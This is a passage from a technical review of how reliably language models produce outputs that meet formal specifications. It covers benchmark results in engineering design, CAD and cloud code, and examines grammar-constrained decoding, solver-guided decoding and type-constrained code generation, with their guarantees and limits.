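- structural slips, such as a missing end-of-module line, which affected more than 243 files

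By the definitions used here, most of these are ordinary grammar errors, because everything named in the specification exists. A short clean-up program could fix several of them before the parser runs.

In engineering design, the main difficulty is at the behaviour layer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) set 101 design tasks in nine fields, such as choosing the parameters of a temperature controller, and tested the answers by simulation. A software library made the models fill in a fixed template, so format rarely caused failures. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the time, and no model passed any task in analog circuit design. The researchers also labelled the causes of failure by hand for some models, allowing several labels per failure. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints together made up 64% of the labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67% for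 Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hallucination, defined as fabricated equations, parameters or designs, made up only 12% and 13%, so eliminating it would leave most of the failed designs unfixed.

Models can produce invalid mechanical parts much more often as the shapes get harder. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing scripts for CadQuery, a Python library that builds solid shapes. A script counted as invalid if it crashed, ran for more than 60 seconds or produced no proper solid, and the models had up to three retries. GPT-5.2 failed on 11.1% of simple shapes, 20% of combined ones and 68% of those that needed advanced operations, such as sweeping a profile along a curve. The average overlap between the valid shapes and the intended parts also fell from 0.59 to 0.23, where 1 is identical. Text2CAD, a model trained for CAD, produced valid solids for 98% of the hardest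 tasks, but their average overlap was only 0.04. The overlap score has no pass mark, so it cannot establish whether a particular part would fit.

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on editing existing projects written with Amazon's CDK, a toolkit for defining cloud resources in ordinary programming languages. All 100 edits from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the right format and fitted into the project, but only 34 passed every test, although the edits passed 53.1% of the individual tests. Syntax errors, broadly defined, caused 40% to 85% of failures, depending on the model. Most of these were incorrect uses of a component's properties, which belong to the vocabulary and relations layers. Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but on average only 26.4% of its attempts succeeded.

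The smallest study, *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025), has the clearest hallucinations. It tested whether models could write a program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open, using signals from an industry-standard catalogue. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all invented signals when the prompt was a one-line request. When the prompt included a list of 20 real signals, they stopped inventing them but chose `Wiping.System.Mode` where the task needed `Wiping.Mode`. Looking up each signal in the catalogue would catch the invented ones but not this error, because `Wiping.System.Mode` is a real signal. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 eventually succeeded, with the help of a code template and error messages. The study shows that such errors occur, but a single task is too little to estimate how often.

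### Which of these rates newer models overtake

Most of these studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. The EngDesign and SWE-InfraBench models date from 2025 or earlier, although Tarasova and colleagues published in 2026. On TLA+, the 26.6% parser pass rate is an average over open-weight models, many of them small. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5 passed the parser on all 26 specifications, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 24. The newest models in the seven studies are GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries in CycleBench. None of the studies covers GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the two success rates of about 34%, in engineering design and cloud code, are probably well below what the best current models would achieve.

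When a study includes an older and a newer model from the same company, the newer model improves more at some layers than at others. In CycleBench, 15.6% of GPT-4o's programs failed to compile, against 3.3% of GPT-5.5's, but the share that compiled and then misbehaved was nearly the same, at 11.6% and 12.3%. A newer model's better compile rate is therefore weak evidence that its compiled programs are more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 had fewer misbehaving programs than either GPT model, so lower rates are possible.

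On TLA+, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o at both layers, but most of its specifications still failed the model checker. GPT-4o passed the parser on 20 specifications and the model checker on one. GPT-5 passed the parser on all 26 and the model checker on seven. Some of its 19 failures may again come from the test environment, since this was one of the strategies in which missing modules had spoiled the open-weight results.

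### What a pass covers

Four of the studies report both pass rates for the same outputs, so we can calculate how often an accepted output was also correct.

| Study and models | Accepted by the first check | Passed the task check | Share of accepted outputs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, eight models, four methods | 83.99% | 72.07% | 86% |
| Zhou and colleagues, seven models | 31.37% | 11.64% | 37% |
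| Bisharat and colleagues, 25 open-weight models, guided prompts | 24.9% | 8.6% | 35% |
| Tarasova and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 34% | 34% |

The second rate is always lower, but the last column varies too much to estimate correctness from a compile rate measured in another field. Part of this variation comes from differences in the first check. Tarasova and colleagues only required an edit to follow the format and fit into the project, whereas Chen and colleagues required a full compilation. A stricter first check removes more of the bad outputs before the second one runs.

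The task checks also differ. A TLA+ specification that passes the model checker satisfies the stated properties in every reachable state of a small version of the system. It can still describe the wrong system if those properties are too weak or if it omits a fairness condition (a rule that an action which stays possible must eventually happen). The cloud tests inspect the template the code generates but don't deploy it. Tarasova and colleagues acknowledge that a solution can pass all of these tests and still be inefficient, misconfigured or insecure.

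Scores that cover only valid outputs can make a less reliable format look better. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write simple parts in CadQuery and as sequences of drawing commands. With drawing commands, the share of invalid outputs rose from 13.3% to 67.3%, but the average overlap with the intended shape improved from 0.54 to 0.71. They attribute the improvement to survivorship, meaning that mostly the easiest parts still produced a solid to score. If each invalid output counts as zero overlap, CadQuery scores higher, at about 0.47 compared with 0.23 for drawing commands.

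A checker can also reject a program that an engineer might accept. CycleBench requires exactly equal values, and three of the 157 programs whose behavior differed from the original differed only in numerical precision or at a numerical boundary. Whether such a program conforms depends on whether the requirement allows a tolerance, and the checker can apply a tolerance only if someone has written it down.

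## What does grammar-constrained decoding guarantee, and what does it leave wrong?

Constrained decoding applies the rules while the model generates its output, rather than after the file is finished, as the checkers in these studies did. The most common version takes its rules from a formal grammar. OpenAI, Google and others offer it for JSON Schema, a language for stating which fields a JSON object must contain and what type of value each may hold.

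### From a schema to a mask

Before generation starts, a program called an engine compiles the schema into a grammar. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a typical translation. The fields of an object become a chain of rules, each leading to the next. A list becomes a rule that refers to itself, so its items can repeat. Alternatives and self-referencing schemas get their own rules.

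During generation, the engine keeps track of its position in the grammar. At step $t$, it computes the allowed set $A_t$, which contains every token that could come next in at least one conforming output. The model meanwhile produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine sets the scores outside $A_t$ to minus infinity. An exponential function turns scores into probabilities, and $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so blocked tokens get probability zero and the rest scale up to sum to one. If $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far, the new distribution is

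$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\alpha_t & \text{if } y_t \in A_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In this procedure, which engineers call masking, the sampler draws a token from $q$, the engine updates its position, and these steps repeat until the sampler draws the end token, which the engine allows only when the output is complete.

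Suppose a user wants one line of a receipt as JSON, with a string called `item` followed by a number called `price`. For simplicity, the grammar fixes the order of the fields and forbids spaces between them.

| Output so far | Allowed next | Examples of what the mask blocks |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` | "Sure, here is the JSON" |
| `{` | `"item"` | Any other field name |
| `{"item":` | A quotation mark | A digit or a brace |
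| `{"item":"coffee` | More text, or a closing quotation mark | A raw line break |
| `{"item":"coffee"` | A comma | A closing brace, since `price` is missing |
| `{"item":"coffee","price":` | A digit or a minus sign | A quotation mark or a dollar sign |
| `{"item":"coffee","price":4.98` | More of the number, or `}` | A unit such as "USD" |
| `{"item":"coffee","price":4.98}` | The end token | Everything else |

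A finite-state machine can track this flat object. It cannot track objects and lists nested to any depth, because its fixed number of states cannot record an unlimited number of open brackets. After a `]`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `]` if the list sits inside another list and `}` if it sits inside an object. Engines for nested structures therefore add a stack. They push a symbol onto it when a bracket opens and remove the symbol when the bracket closes, so the top of the stack shows which bracket must close next.

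Tokens complicate this because they don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the opening quotation mark of the next field name. Some symbols take several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `bvand`, an operator in a logic language. After the tokens `b` and `v`, the parser's state has not changed because no symbol is complete, but only three operators remain possible.

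An engine must therefore work out which sequences of symbols each token could finish or begin. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms needed tens of minutes to do this for common grammars, that its own algorithm is about 18 times faster, and that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. To save time, the engine Syncode deliberately looks at only the first two symbols of each token, which lets some invalid tokens through (Li, Dong and colleagues, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, 2026).

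Slowness used to be a serious objection to masking. Vocabularies range from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 to 262,000 in Gemma 3, and a naive engine runs the parser on every token at every step. Li and colleagues combine the conditions for all tokens into a single machine that reads the stack once per step. This machine computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON.

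Masking can even save time. Where the grammar permits only one continuation, such as `"price":`, an engine can insert it without running the model, as Guidance does. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured a median of 6.37 milliseconds per token on function-call schemas with Guidance and 15.40 without an engine.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Masking guarantees structurally valid output if the engine's grammar matches the schema exactly, the engine computes the set of allowed tokens correctly, and the output reaches its end token before the length limit.

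The guarantee doesn't extend to the content. In the receipt example, any text can follow `"item":` and any number can follow `"price":`. A schema can list a field's permitted values, which covers part of the vocabulary layer. But rules that relate several values, as in the laptop order, generally need other methods.

Geng and colleagues tested constrained-decoding engines on 9,558 JSON schemas from real projects and distinguished three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its test output is valid. It has true coverage if it permits every valid output and no invalid one. Testing cannot measure true coverage, because a schema usually allows infinitely many outputs.

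The table shows declared and empirical coverage for simple function calls and for large schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields. Each open-source engine ran with the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and had 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 more to generate the output. OpenAI's service used OpenAI's own model, so its rows are not directly comparable to the others.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
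|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

XGrammar accepted 69% of the large schemas but produced valid output for only 28%. Some of the gaps between accepted and valid are due to time limits, especially for Outlines, and others arise because an engine ignores a rule it cannot express. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through at least one invalid document in 38 of the 45 categories, and Guidance did so in one. Guidance more often refused to compile a schema, with errors in 25 categories compared with XGrammar's three. For a hard specification, refusing is safer because the user learns that the guarantee does not apply.

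These engines have since changed, but the problem persists. *DConstrain* (2026), which presents an engine for diffusion models, tested XGrammar 0.2.8 on 305 schemas that its own engine had rejected. XGrammar compiled 298 of them. For 124 of those, a limited search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar accepted although it broke the schema. An older version accepted the same invalid texts for 123 of the 124.

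The sample is deliberately hard, with schemas that use `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one of several alternatives, or `allOf`, which requires it to match all of them. A grammar can easily express "at least one", but "exactly one" also requires excluding values that match more than one alternative. *STAGE* (2026) reports a more typical rate, with XGrammar compiling 798 of 851 test schemas. The other 53 used unsupported features such as `multipleOf`, which requires a number to be a multiple of another.

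The length condition can fail even with a perfect grammar. At each step, the mask may allow the model to open another nested list, and it does not make the model close the ones already open. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the token limit from 512 to 4,096 and found no material improvement in how often outputs satisfied their schemas. It proposes measuring how far the current position is from one where the output could end, and steering generation towards such a position.

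With masking, the measured share of valid outputs is therefore often slightly below 100%. In a timing test by Reddy and colleagues on mathematics problems, 90.8% to 98.0% of masked outputs followed the required format, depending on the model.

### How masking distorts the model's distribution

Suppose a model gives opening A a probability of 0.9 and opening B a probability of 0.1. Without a mask, A leads to a conforming ending only 1% of the time, while B always does. The mask permits both openings because each can lead to a conforming output, so the sampler still picks A 90% of the time. The mask then forces the model into one of A's rare conforming endings.

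A sampler that followed the model's own preferences among conforming outputs would behave differently. Opening A leads to a conforming output with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and B with probability $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The share of conforming outputs that start with A is therefore

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 8\%.$$

Rejection sampling is one way to get the right share. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes it as drawing whole outputs without a mask and discarding those that break the constraint. In this example, it would take about nine attempts to get each conforming output. With a strict grammar and a long output, it could take millions.

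Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named and formalized the problem. They define the expected future grammaticality $c(y_{\le t})$ as the probability that the model, continuing without a mask from the tokens $y_{\le t}$, would produce a conforming output. The correct rule for choosing the next token is then

$$Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; c(y_{\le t})}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; c(y_{<t}, v)}.$$

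Masking amounts to replacing $c$ with 1 whenever it is above zero. In the example, $c$ is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, but masking treats both as 1. Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is intractable for a neural network.

In a small experiment, Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allows only `00000` and any five-digit string starting with 1, just 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the grammar permits only `00000`.

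Their algorithm, ASAp, learns $c$ by repeated sampling. It starts as ordinary masking, with $c = 1$ for every beginning that can still lead to a conforming output. After each sample, it works backwards through the tokens and lowers its estimates of $c$ according to how much probability fell on blocked tokens at each step. In the A/B example, a few samples starting with A would show that most of the probability after A falls on outputs that don't conform, and the algorithm would then choose A less often. The estimates provably never fall below the true values and converge to them.

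But ASAp converges slowly, and a faithful distribution doesn't always produce more correct answers. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. On one string-manipulation task, ASAp gave the correct program 1,588 times and masking did so 12 times. On another, ASAp gave it 69 times and masking 363 times, because ASAp had barely converged and masking happened to favour the most likely outcome. The two methods solved almost the same set of problems. Even full convergence only restores the model's own probabilities, which helps when the right program is already likely under the model.

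ASAp is too slow for most uses. Özgü and colleagues report that it took about 84 minutes to produce one database query under a full SQL grammar. Their alternative, SHIM, estimates $c$ in advance. They draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for a grammar, label each by whether it parses, and train a small model to predict that label from the parser's position and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM uses this prediction to adjust the probabilities of only the allowed tokens, so the masking guarantee still holds.

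Across 14 small logic grammars, Özgü and colleagues' method produced a distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Their SQL results cover only four queries, and plain masking was best on one of them. Because they measured closeness to the model's distribution, it is still unknown whether their method produces more correct queries. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to suit the grammar, and reports an average gain of 9.8 points in output quality under masking.

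### Which failures masking cures

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or writing function calls. Chavan compared each model's output without a mask to its output with Outlines and with XGrammar. Schema validity and content were scored separately. To score content, Chavan compared extracted values with the expected ones and checked that function calls had the right names and parameters.

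Both engines raised validity to 100% for every model. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema, while Outlines took several seconds on average. The other scores are in the table.

| Model | Valid without a mask | Content score without a mask | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
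| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each model wrote only 14 outputs per setting, so the individual cases are more informative than the averages. A rate of 78.6% means 11 valid outputs, and the five models together had eight invalid ones to fix.

In the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, where the schema required a number. When the mask blocked the quotation mark, the models wrote `4.98`, and their content scores on that task rose from 0 to 1. Masking can fully correct this kind of error, where the value is right and only its type is wrong.

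Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without a mask, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one call. A stricter schema could have forced a second call but could not have ensured that it was sensible. On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar wrote both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got a perfect content score because the scoring checked only that the body was present.

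### Valid objects with wrong values

Chavan's models gained accuracy under masking, but Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that it lowered accuracy. The main experiment tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short synthetic problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Ray compared a prompt that merely requested JSON to a mask that enforced a schema containing only the answer.

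| Measure | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Masking cut the share of correct answers almost in half, but many of the lost answers had been inside broken JSON. For software that needs a valid object, the difference is one point, which is within the margin of error. The change in the last row is more serious for such software, because a parser rejects a malformed object, letting the program try again, but accepts a valid object with a wrong answer.

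The loss was much larger in Ray's second experiment, where Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with and without the mask, but with the mask, the share with correct details fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 failures with the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong. For instance, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one.

Masking alone should not have this effect. If an unmasked output is valid, the mask would have allowed every token in it. Since all 200 unmasked entries were valid, a mask that matched the schema exactly should have left nearly all of them unchanged. Something else must have differed between the two runs. The engine's grammar may have been stricter than the schema, for example about spacing or field order, or the prompts or serving software may have differed. The same doubt applies to one set of problems in the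 main experiment, where 98.7% of unmasked outputs were valid, yet accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5% under the mask. Ray's figures are better evidence about particular software setups than about masking in general, though a user of that setup would still have booked the wrong meetings.

### Drafting before masking

The distortion should be worst where $\alpha_t$, the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens, is small. Reddy and colleagues call this the feasible mass. When a model would begin an answer with "Ok" but the schema requires `{`, the feasible mass is close to zero and the mask forces the model into an unlikely sequence. In one of their examples, the task was to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ and return only the answer as JSON. The masked model returned 27, the value of $2x - 1$, instead of 14.

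In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first drafts a free-form answer without the mask. It then writes the structured output under the mask, with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the required tokens more probable, so the mask changes the model's token probabilities less.

The tests covered six models on four sets of problems. The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first column counts correct answers in any format, and the others count only answers that are correct and valid.

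| Model size | Free-form answer | JSON requested in the prompt | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Reddy and colleagues compare masking with free-form answers and conclude that masking lowers scores by 10 to 30 points. This comparison fairly measures lost ability, but a free-form answer does not meet the specification. Compared with simply requesting JSON, masking barely lowered scores here and sometimes raised them slightly. The draft improved on both for every model.

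Longer outputs don't explain the gain. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the draft still raised accuracy from 6.4% to 15.8% for the 1B model and from 28.6% to 32.2% for the 8B model. The draft added only about 13% more time for the 7B model.

The method depends on the draft being right. Across the four models tested, a correct draft led to a correct final output in 73% to 84% of cases, and the second step spoiled the rest. A wrong draft led to a correct output in at most 3.3% of cases. Chavan suggests that drafting could restore the missing email call, but this seems doubtful because Qwen3-0.6B left the call out even without a mask, and its draft might well do the same.

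### When masking helps and when it harms

Masking helps most when a model has the right content but often gets the format wrong. The receipt prices are one case. A larger one is FOLIO, a set of problems that require translating sentences into formal logic. The six models in the study by Reddy and colleagues produced a correct and valid translation at most 1% of the time with instructions alone, and 15% to 23% of the time with a mask.

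Accuracy also depends on whether the schema leaves room for reasoning. Geng and colleagues put a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field, and Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher on grade-school mathematics problems with XGrammar than without a mask (83.7% against 80.1%). Reddy and colleagues also put the steps before the answer and found a similar gain for the same model and problem set, from 76.8% to 80.9%. Ray ran a smaller test, with four models and 20 problems of each type. When the schema held only an answer, 26.8% of outputs were correct and usable, compared with 36.5% when it included a rationale and 40.7% when the model reasoned freely first.

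Restrictive schemas can make answers less accurate. When Reddy and colleagues required the answer to be an integer instead of a string, the masked accuracy of the 1.5B model fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. They report a drop of 18.6 points for the 3B model, but the starting figure they give, 81.58%, is the 7B model's score in their main results. The drop would be about 10 points from the 3B model's own score of 73.24%. Geng and colleagues describe a way this could happen. If a model is about to write "89,000" in a number field and the schema blocks the comma, it may write an extra zero instead and end up with 890000.

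Masking helps less when a model already writes valid output. *STAGE* reports that only 0.1% of Qwen3-4B's unmasked outputs failed to parse. Masking raised a structure score from 92.1 to 95.2 but lowered exact matches with the reference from 38.4% to 34.3%. After further training on the task, masking lowered schema validity by four points, which could not happen if the guarantee's conditions held.

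Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. An exact mask would rarely change anything for a stronger model whose outputs almost always conform, by the same argument as for the calendar entries. Qwen3-4B fits this pattern in Chavan's test, where all its outputs were valid and its content score was perfect both without a mask and with XGrammar. For such models, a mismatch between the engine's grammar and the schema may be a bigger danger than the distortion.

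## Can decoding enforce rules that go beyond grammar?

A mask built from the laptop schema would allow the faulty order described earlier, which paired an i7 with 8 GB of memory. To block it, the rules behind the mask must describe how the processor and memory values relate.

### Why a grammar struggles with "if"

Most engines use context-free grammars, in which a rule has the same options wherever it appears. The battery rule allows "standard" or "extended" whatever the graphics-card rule produced earlier. To require an extended battery with a dedicated card, the grammar needs two versions of the order, one with a dedicated card and an extended battery, and one with an integrated card and either battery.

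Each further condition can split these versions again. The laptop that Previti and colleagues use as their example has five fields and three rules:

1. A dedicated graphics card requires an extended battery.
2. An i7 or i9 processor requires at least 16 GB of memory.
3. Memory of 16 GB or more requires an extended battery.

The fields allow 108 combinations, of which 45 obey all three rules, so a grammar could list those 45. But the largest problem in their tests has 3,189 variables. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be $2^{3189}$ combinations, too many to list.

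### Solving before each choice

Specification-guided decoding, which Previti and colleagues developed mainly at Ericsson, uses a solver to handle rules that go beyond grammar. A solver is a program that determines whether at least one assignment of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic formulas.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the specification plus the values chosen so far. Before the model fills in a variable $x$, the solver computes its feasible domain:

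$$\text{dom}_{\mathcal{F}}(x) = \{\, v \in \text{dom}(x) \mid \exists \mu : \mu \models \mathcal{F} \text{ and } \mu(x) = v \,\}.$$

In words, a value $v$ stays available for $x$ only if some complete assignment $\mu$ satisfies every rule and sets $x$ to $v$. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers with $0 < x < 5$, $0 < y < 3$ and $x + y < 4$, the feasible values of $x$ are 1 and 2.

The method then builds a small grammar that allows only the feasible values, and the model chooses one with disallowed tokens masked. If only one value is left, the method writes it in without calling the model. Either way, it adds the value to $\mathcal{F}$ and moves to the next variable. The table traces the method on the prompt "Generate a configuration for a gaming laptop."

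| Field | Permitted by the schema | Feasible at this step | Value | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | i5, i7, i9 | i5, i7, i9 | i7 | Model |
| Memory | 8, 16, 32 GB | 16, 32 GB | 16 GB | Model |
| Graphics | Integrated, dedicated | Integrated, dedicated | Dedicated | Model |
| Disk | 256, 512, 1024 | 256, 512, 1024 | 1024 | Model |
| Battery | Standard, extended | Extended | Extended | Solver |

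Once the model picks the i7, which requires at least 16 GB of memory, it can no longer choose 8 GB, so it cannot produce the faulty order. It must also choose an extended battery, because that much memory requires one.

The method requires a specification with at least one solution. Every partial order can then be completed, by induction. If some solution agrees with the choices made so far, the next variable's feasible domain is not empty, and every value in it belongs to a solution that agrees with those choices. A solution therefore remains whichever value the model picks. After the last variable, that solution is the output.

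Previti and colleagues tested specification-guided decoding on 89 problems in areas such as product configuration, scheduling and routing, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They compared it with a method in which the model proposes a value and the solver accepts or blocks it. Specification-guided decoding was faster on most problems because it made fewer calls to the model. In the median problem, the solver on its own filled in 51% of the variables.

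Solving took a median of only 1.1% of the running time, partly because calls to a large model are slow. Previti and colleagues also chose problems whose feasible domains the solver could compute repeatedly within their budget, and they acknowledge that other specifications may exceed practical limits.

### When a conforming output ignores the prompt

If the prompt specifies a standard battery and the model starts the order with an i7, the finished order will satisfy every rule but include an extended battery instead.

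A second variant of the method can undo earlier choices. Before each choice, it prompts the model to judge whether any feasible value suits the prompt. When only the extended battery is left, the model should output "no". The method then adds a rule against extended batteries and undoes choices, latest first, until a solution exists again. In this example it has to go back to the processor, because the only laptops with a standard battery have an i5, 8 GB and integrated graphics. The second attempt therefore produces that configuration. If no solution is left, the method reports this instead of returning an output.

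Previti and colleagues tested this variant on 98 problem-prompt pairs. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 92 outputs of the forward-only method conflicted with the prompt, compared with 13 after backtracking. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the number fell from 90 to 14. They kept only pairs in which both variants had run into a conflict, so 92 of 98 does not indicate how often the forward-only method's outputs conflict with ordinary prompts. The scores also measure agreement with a model's reading of the prompt, which may differ from what the user meant.

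The added bans are permanent, which can remove good solutions. For example, a user may want an i7 and accept an extended battery only with a dedicated graphics card. If the model has already chosen integrated graphics, it rejects the extended battery, and the method bans that battery permanently. The ban also eliminates the i7 with a dedicated card, which the user would have accepted. Previti and colleagues chose permanent bans because, when the domains are finite, the number of bans can't exceed the total number of values, whereas the number of bans that depend on other choices could grow exponentially. They recommend the method for preferences that concern one variable at a time.

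### Type rules for code

A laptop order has a fixed list of fields, but a program introduces its own variables and functions, so the rules for the next token depend on what the earlier code declared. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) enforce such rules for a subset of TypeScript.

In one of their examples, a function has stored a number in `num` and the code so far ends in `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` requires text. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but does not compile. The type-constrained method records the type of every name and searches for a chain of operations that leads from a number to text. It finds `.toString()` and rejects the comma, and the model then completes the call correctly.

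This search is too slow to run for every token in the vocabulary. When Mündler and colleagues tried that, every task exceeded its five-minute limit. Their method instead draws one token, tests it, and draws another only if the test fails. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token passed 99.4% of the time.

On two sets of short programming tasks, the method reduced compilation errors by 75% and 52%. Perfect syntax masking could have removed only 9% and 5% of the original errors. The median time per task rose by 39% and 52%. Most of the remaining errors came from programs that never finished, because the model fell into a loop after the method blocked a token.

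The share of programs that passed their tests improved much less. The experiment could hardly have shown a decline, because Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the failures. Biagiola and colleagues ran the same method on the same six models but applied the constraint from the start. The table shows the share of HumanEval tasks solved in each study. The studies used different sampling settings, so the columns are comparable only within a study.

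| Model | Mündler and colleagues: no constraint | Constraint after a failed compile | Biagiola and colleagues: no constraint | Constraint always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
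| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

Biagiola and colleagues trace the loss to valid TypeScript that the method does not support. For instance, TypeScript lets a program call a function that it defines further down. One program did this with the function `isPalindrome`. The constraint blocked that name after the first two letters, and the model wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that does something else. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B had written 4,231 programs that compiled. The method's type checker would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

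A set of rules is sound if it admits only valid programs and complete if it admits all of them. To isolate the effect of completeness, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration format whose syntax a grammar can cover in full. With the complete grammar, exact matches with the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and stayed at 62.5% for the much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next. When they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's exact matches fell to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time. Banning comments made no difference. The damage seems to depend on how habitually the model uses the banned form, as it did with the prompt rules that Tang tested.

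Taken together, the two studies suggest generating freely and switching on an incomplete constraint only after the compiler rejects a program.

### Rules about every possible continuation

Mündler and colleagues built their checker for one language. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a general framework in which the user supplies a grammar and one or more "pruners", functions that remove rule-breaking programs.

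ChopChop's introductory task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After `1+2`, another plus sign would end the second number at 2, which is even, so ChopChop blocks it. ChopChop allows a second `2` because the number could still become 221, which is odd, and `1+221` is even.

To decide whether to allow a token, ChopChop first describes all the programs that could complete the text so far. This set is infinite, but its structure repeats, so a finite graph with loops can represent it. The pruners then cut this graph down, and ChopChop allows the token if any program remains. For some rules, no algorithm can always determine whether one does, so a pruner may allow a token that can't lead to a valid program. A final check still ensures that every returned program obeys the rules.

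In one test, models with 7 to 13 billion parameters had to rewrite short programs without changing what they compute. In the setting where the baselines did best, 124 of 150 attempts succeeded with ChopChop, compared with 39 with only a grammar constraint and 26 without constraints. The grammar could still let a model switch from code to English. For example, a sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version" parsed as a series of function calls. ChopChop blocked it because the words were undefined variables.

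Nagy and colleagues also had the models write TypeScript. Without constraints, 72% of programs compiled. The share fell to 60% with a grammar alone, because the grammar covered only a small part of the language. With ChopChop, 86% compiled. Software from Mündler and colleagues reached 96%, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its wider coverage of TypeScript. ChopChop usually added 50 to 230 milliseconds per token. On the same hardware, the largest model took 81 milliseconds to produce a token.

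### Starting from a complete draft

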